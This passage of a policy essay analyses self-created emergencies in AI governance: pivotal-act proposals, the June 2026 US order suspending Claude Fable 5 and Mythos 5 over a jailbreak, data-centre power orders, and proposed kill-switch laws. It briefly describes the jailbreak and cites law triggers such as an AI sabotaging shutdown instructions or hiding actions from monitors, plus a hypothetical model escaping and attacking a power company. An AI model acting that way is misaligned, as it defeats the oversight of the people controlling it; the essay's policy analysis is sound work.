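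The manufacturer may also have contributed to the emergency. If the car cannot stop because the company fitted cheap brakes, the pedestrian it hits still has a complaint, even if the car chose perfectly between two pedestrians. This case is easier than the driver's muffler because the company knows before selling any cars that some will face such emergencies, and it can spend money on preventing them. The developer of the pursuing program is in the same position. Before anyone approves its plan for chasing its agents, it should have to show that it did what it reasonably could to contain them.

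### Pivotal acts

The most extreme plan of this kind is for a developer to use a powerful AI to end the danger from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that if one group built a safe and powerful system, others would soon build unsafe ones. Someone would therefore have to use the first system for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he was not recommending this, only indicating how drastic the act would have to be. He has since campaigned for an international ban on building such systems.

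The argument for destroying a rival's chips is one of necessity. If the rival is about to release something that will kill everyone, destroying its chips is plainly the lesser evil, and the situation seems at least as grave as what Walzer calls a supreme emergency. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win the AI race permanently only by conquering or disabling its competitor, but they call a surprise attack on a peaceful rival a "moral abomination".

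Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected to the idea that an AI company should shut down its competitors by force in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments* (2022). He argued that intending to do this gives competitors good reason to fear the company, which makes cooperation harder long before anyone has the means to act. He also thought that a company with convincing evidence of the danger could show it to outsiders, who might then enforce limits.

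His first objection applies even if the act would be justified when the time came. Rivals who learn of the plan may rush to finish their own systems, or hide them, and so help cause the emergency the plan was meant to address. The planner would then have contributed to that emergency before building anything.

The plan also reverses the usual order of a self-created emergency. Robinson's driver causes a fire and then looks for a way to stop it. The developer builds a dangerous system because it intends to use it to stop a greater danger, so the use has to justify the building. If the system turns out to be uncontrollable, or the developer's managers become too afraid to use it, the developer has only added to the danger. It would need to be confident of success before it started, and Hubinger's remark that there is no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe suggests that nobody can justify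 that confidence.

Necessity also requires that the danger be imminent and that there be no other way to avert it. A pivotal act fails both conditions while governments can still negotiate and companies can still pause. If those options run out, the developer may be the only party able to act, but it will also be the only judge of whether they have run out. It could prepare by agreeing in advance with several governments on what evidence would justify acting and who would have to approve. With that agreement, the developer would no longer be acting alone. If it can't get the agreement, it is probably wrong to be confident that the world would thank it afterwards.

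## Government emergency powers over AI

Government officials may ask for exceptional powers to deal with an AI danger they helped to create. Governments buy AI systems, compete with other countries to have the best ones, and decide how strictly to regulate the companies that build them, and officials who do these things badly can add to the danger. If a developer should not decide alone when AI has become dangerous enough to justify drastic action, a government is still the obvious alternative, because it can bind every company at once and voters can remove it.

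### The order of 12 June 2026

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. Anthropic switched off both for everyone worldwide rather than try to sort its customers by nationality, and left its other models running.

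The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the problem. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases.

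Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account, because the government did not publish its own. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and it had said that someone would probably find a far more general one eventually. But if other models could do the same thing, as Anthropic claimed, switching off two models made the public little safer. The ban also took those models away from defenders, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was holding up legitimate work.

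The order distinguished users by nationality, which fit export law better than it fit the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and an order aimed at the jailbreak would have required Anthropic to fix the safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirms that Commerce sent the letter, and Commerce probably chose nationality because its powers allowed it to restrict access on that basis.

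### Urgent, but probably not a legal emergency

Those powers most likely came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent many of these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but they usually concern particular buyers. Just Security calls an order covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

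If that was the basis, the June order was urgent but did not use emergency powers, since the government can use the Act without declaring an emergency. This left Anthropic with less protection than a declared emergency might have given it. The president has to publish a declaration of emergency and renew it every year. The June order had no known end date, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the Act, but such claims are harder to win.

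It negotiated instead. On 26 June Commerce let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Baran reports that in its withdrawal letter Commerce relied on a new risk assessment and on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The government therefore gained influence over later releases that Congress had never given it.

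The government had not created the jailbreak, but it was partly responsible for its own lack of alternatives. Anthropic says US officials took part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, so they had a chance to object earlier. The administration had also spent more than a year removing restrictions on AI. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind a Biden-era export rule for AI, and in an executive order in early June 2026 it praised the results of cutting such constraints. According to Just Security, without broader safety rules Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors of a later bill complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law".

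The lack of a statute contributed too little to the emergency to justify stopping the government from acting. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, a hospital with vulnerable software would have been in danger, and the hospital was not to blame for the lack of a statute. But that lack does weaken any claim to keep acting in the same way, much as Barak would not let Israel's interrogators turn improvisation into policy.

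Some people also questioned the motive for the June order, suspecting that it was part of the dispute over labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Commerce could have answered them by publishing what it feared, what would fix it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

### Power plants and data centres

The US government's contribution to an emergency is easier to see in electricity, where it encouraged demand while holding back one source of supply. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency, blaming the previous administration for inadequate supplies and an unreliable grid. The declaration left wind and solar out of its definition of energy, and the same day he suspended new federal approvals for wind farms. The next day he appeared with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in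 AI data centres, and promised to use emergency declarations to help them get power.

The orders keeping power plants open were issued under a much older law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to run when he finds an emergency, which can include "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy". The law applies no matter who caused the increase. Orders that conflict with environmental rules last up to 90 days, but the Secretary can renew them. In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used this power to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania from closing at the end of the month. He renewed both orders, and by the end of the year had issued similar orders for plants in several other states.

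The government argues that the country is closing reliable plants faster than it can replace them. In a July 2025 study, the Energy Department warned that blackout hours could rise about a hundredfold by 2030 if planned closures went ahead. A closed plant is also hard to reopen, so officials would rather act too early than too late.

Michigan's attorney general and several environmental groups reply that the closure of the Campbell plant was not an emergency, because it had been planned for years. State regulators had approved it, the owner had bought a gas plant as a replacement, and the regional grid operator had secured enough supply for the summer. Keeping Campbell open had cost about $80 million by the end of September 2025, and customers across the region have to pay. These objections concern whether there was an emergency at all, and they do not depend on whether data centres had increased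 demand for electricity.

Data centres account for much of the expected growth in demand. The department's own study attributed to them about half of the roughly 100 gigawatts of growth in peak demand expected by 2030. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., expected them to account for about 30 of 32 gigawatts of growth between 2024 and 2030. But the government isn't responsible for all of the demand from data centres, since companies would have built many of them without federal help. A forecast for 2030 is also weak evidence of who caused a shortage in Michigan in 2025, if there was one.

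Suppose, with invented figures, that a region will be 2 gigawatts short on the hottest afternoons, and that new data centres use 3. The region would have been short even without federal support if that support accounts for 0.5 gigawatts of the data centres' use, but not if it accounts for 2.5. In either case, the government should first ask whether the data centres could take 2 gigawatts less from the grid on those afternoons, for instance by running their own generators. If they could, the government would not need the coal plant.

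Courts had settled little of this by the end of 2025. Michigan and the environmental groups had to ask the Energy Department to reconsider before they could take the Campbell case to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That court had not yet ruled, although the first 90-day order had expired in August. Fifteen states had also sued over the declaration itself in May 2025, arguing that there was no energy emergency and that agencies were using the declaration to skip environmental reviews. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end the emergency.

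### Reporting and preparation

Some laws on AI emergencies give the state information but no power to stop anything. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. They have 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so advocates of stricter rules want it to cover more cases, such as the agents' attacks of that summer.

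Early incident reports would help a court decide who contributed to a disaster, because they record what the developer and the state knew and when. If a company warned officials in March and they did nothing until people died in June, the report would be the best evidence against those officials. But under California's *SB 53*, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law. The state has good reasons to keep details of a security flaw secret, but it could publish the date of each warning and what it did in response.

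China's national emergency plan has listed AI among the dangers to monitor since February 2025, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) recommends that regulators go further by requiring developers to commit in advance to tests and to safeguards that apply once a model crosses a danger threshold. It compares these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

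The proposal suits self-created emergencies well because a developer has to choose its response before it has a crisis to exploit or a product to protect. It concerns what developers do before an emergency, so it creates no exceptional power that would have to lapse. But the government would still have a conflict of interest, because the Chinese state promotes AI as well as regulating it, and its own officials would judge how serious an incident was.

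### Powers to switch models off

American officials have little clear authority to halt an AI model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think existing emergency powers may allow restrictions in a true emergency, but that agencies will need new legislation for more routine restrictions. They also expect developers to challenge restrictions on model releases as violations of the constitutional right to free speech. Several bills would give officials clearer authority.

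The most detailed proposal is *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order requires only a preliminary finding and lapses after 45 days at most. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new written finding on the current facts each time.

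These rules would have had a limited effect in June. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period. Under the bill, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order follows, and the Secretary does not have to publish it. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, but the Secretary would have had 30 days to hold it and decide.

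The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export law for that purpose. An official who gave another reason, such as the risk that a foreign rival would obtain the model, could argue that the limit did not apply.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, relies more on events than on predictions. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system that had sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hidden its actions from monitors, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. An outside judge can verify such events more easily than a claim that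 catastrophe was imminent, but waiting for them may delay action too long. Another trigger, that a system pursued a goal its developer never intended, is much vaguer. The company would have 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and could later go to an appeals court, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Neither Anadolu Agency nor the sponsors' summary mentions an expiry date.

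In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California officials be able to halt a model immediately. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could immediately ask a court to suspend the order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is for cases where companies refuse to act. The panel also wanted the state to be able to cap the use of AI to build better AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not binding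 unless the legislature passes them.

California is also a customer. Newsom's office has promoted a 50 per cent discount on Claude for state agencies, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Buying Claude contributes very little to the danger, but a state whose offices depend on a model may be slow to switch it off.

In the same week, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such a phrase gives officials no measurable test. The objection matters more if officials have a stake in whether a model meets the test, since a vague test is easier to interpret in their own favor.

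Senator Bernie Sanders has called AI a "national emergency" and, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, plans to revive his bill on superintelligence in January. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets up safety reviews. Despite the senator's language, this is ordinary legislation. Congress would make the decision in public, and no official would gain power by declaring an emergency.

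| Power | Who may have contributed to the danger | Who decides there is one | Who reviews the decision | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Anthropic, and a government that had no better law ready | Commerce Department | Courts, on narrow grounds | No known date; withdrawn after 18 days |
| Power-plant orders | Data-centre companies, utilities, and a government that promotes data centres | Energy Secretary | The department, then an appeals court | 90 days, renewable |
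| Frontier Act | The developer, and officials who failed to act on earlier warnings | Commerce Secretary | The department, then a court once the order is final | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, and any agency that pressed for a risky use | Homeland Security Secretary | The same Secretary, then an appeals court | No expiry date in the sponsors' summary |
| California's proposal | The developer, and the state as regulator and customer | State officials | A court, which could suspend the order | When the imminent danger has passed |

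*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which an international consortium would run the world's only project to build human-level AI. The consortium would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting dangerous training or withdrawing models, and regulators would practise using it in regular drills. The drills are a good idea, since officials who have never shut down a model may fail to do so in an emergency. But if the consortium's own system became dangerous, the people who built it would also be running the emergency response. There would be no rival developer to consult and perhaps few independent experts, so a separate body with its own staff would need the power to stop the consortium.

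### When a state's contribution should disqualify it

A government should not lose its emergency powers merely for promoting AI. Nearly every government promotes it, and disqualifying them all would leave nobody to act. Nor should a government lose these powers for regulating too little, unless its officials had clear warnings, could have prevented the danger by lawful means, and chose not to. International law's requirement that a state's contribution to the emergency be substantial is a reasonable start, but the awards against Argentina show that "substantial" needs a more precise test.

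The clearest ground for disqualification would be evidence that officials wanted the emergency. A memo that rejected a cheap repair because a crisis would justify new powers would be enough. Without such evidence, a court could ask whether the danger would have arisen without the government's conduct and whether the government can still remove it by ordinary means. If the Energy Secretary could prevent a shortage by asking data centres to use less power for a few hours, he should not be able to keep citing that shortage to renew a coal-plant order. In a case about an AI model, the court would want to know whether officials had tested the model, what they had advised, and whether they had asked the developer to loosen the model's safeguards.

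Disqualification need not mean that the model keeps running. The first order could stand for a few weeks, since somebody has to act, while another body decides whether to extend it. Under the Frontier Act, the Commerce Secretary issues the provisional order, is responsible for the hearing on it, and then decides whether to make it final. Congress could require a court or an independent panel to approve every final order. As with Ackerman's votes, nobody would first have to prove who caused the danger. The bill already requires licensed outside assessors to warn the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, and they could give the panel the same evidence. But they depend on Commerce for their licences, so the panel should also be able to appoint its own experts.

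A government's emergency powers should also depend on what it stands to gain from them. Suppose a defence agency presses a developer to remove a model's safeguards against hacking, and the model then escapes and attacks a power company. The agency should be able to order the developer to shut that model down at once. If it also asks for control over every other developer's models, someone else should decide whether to grant it, because the agency would gain from an attack it helped cause.
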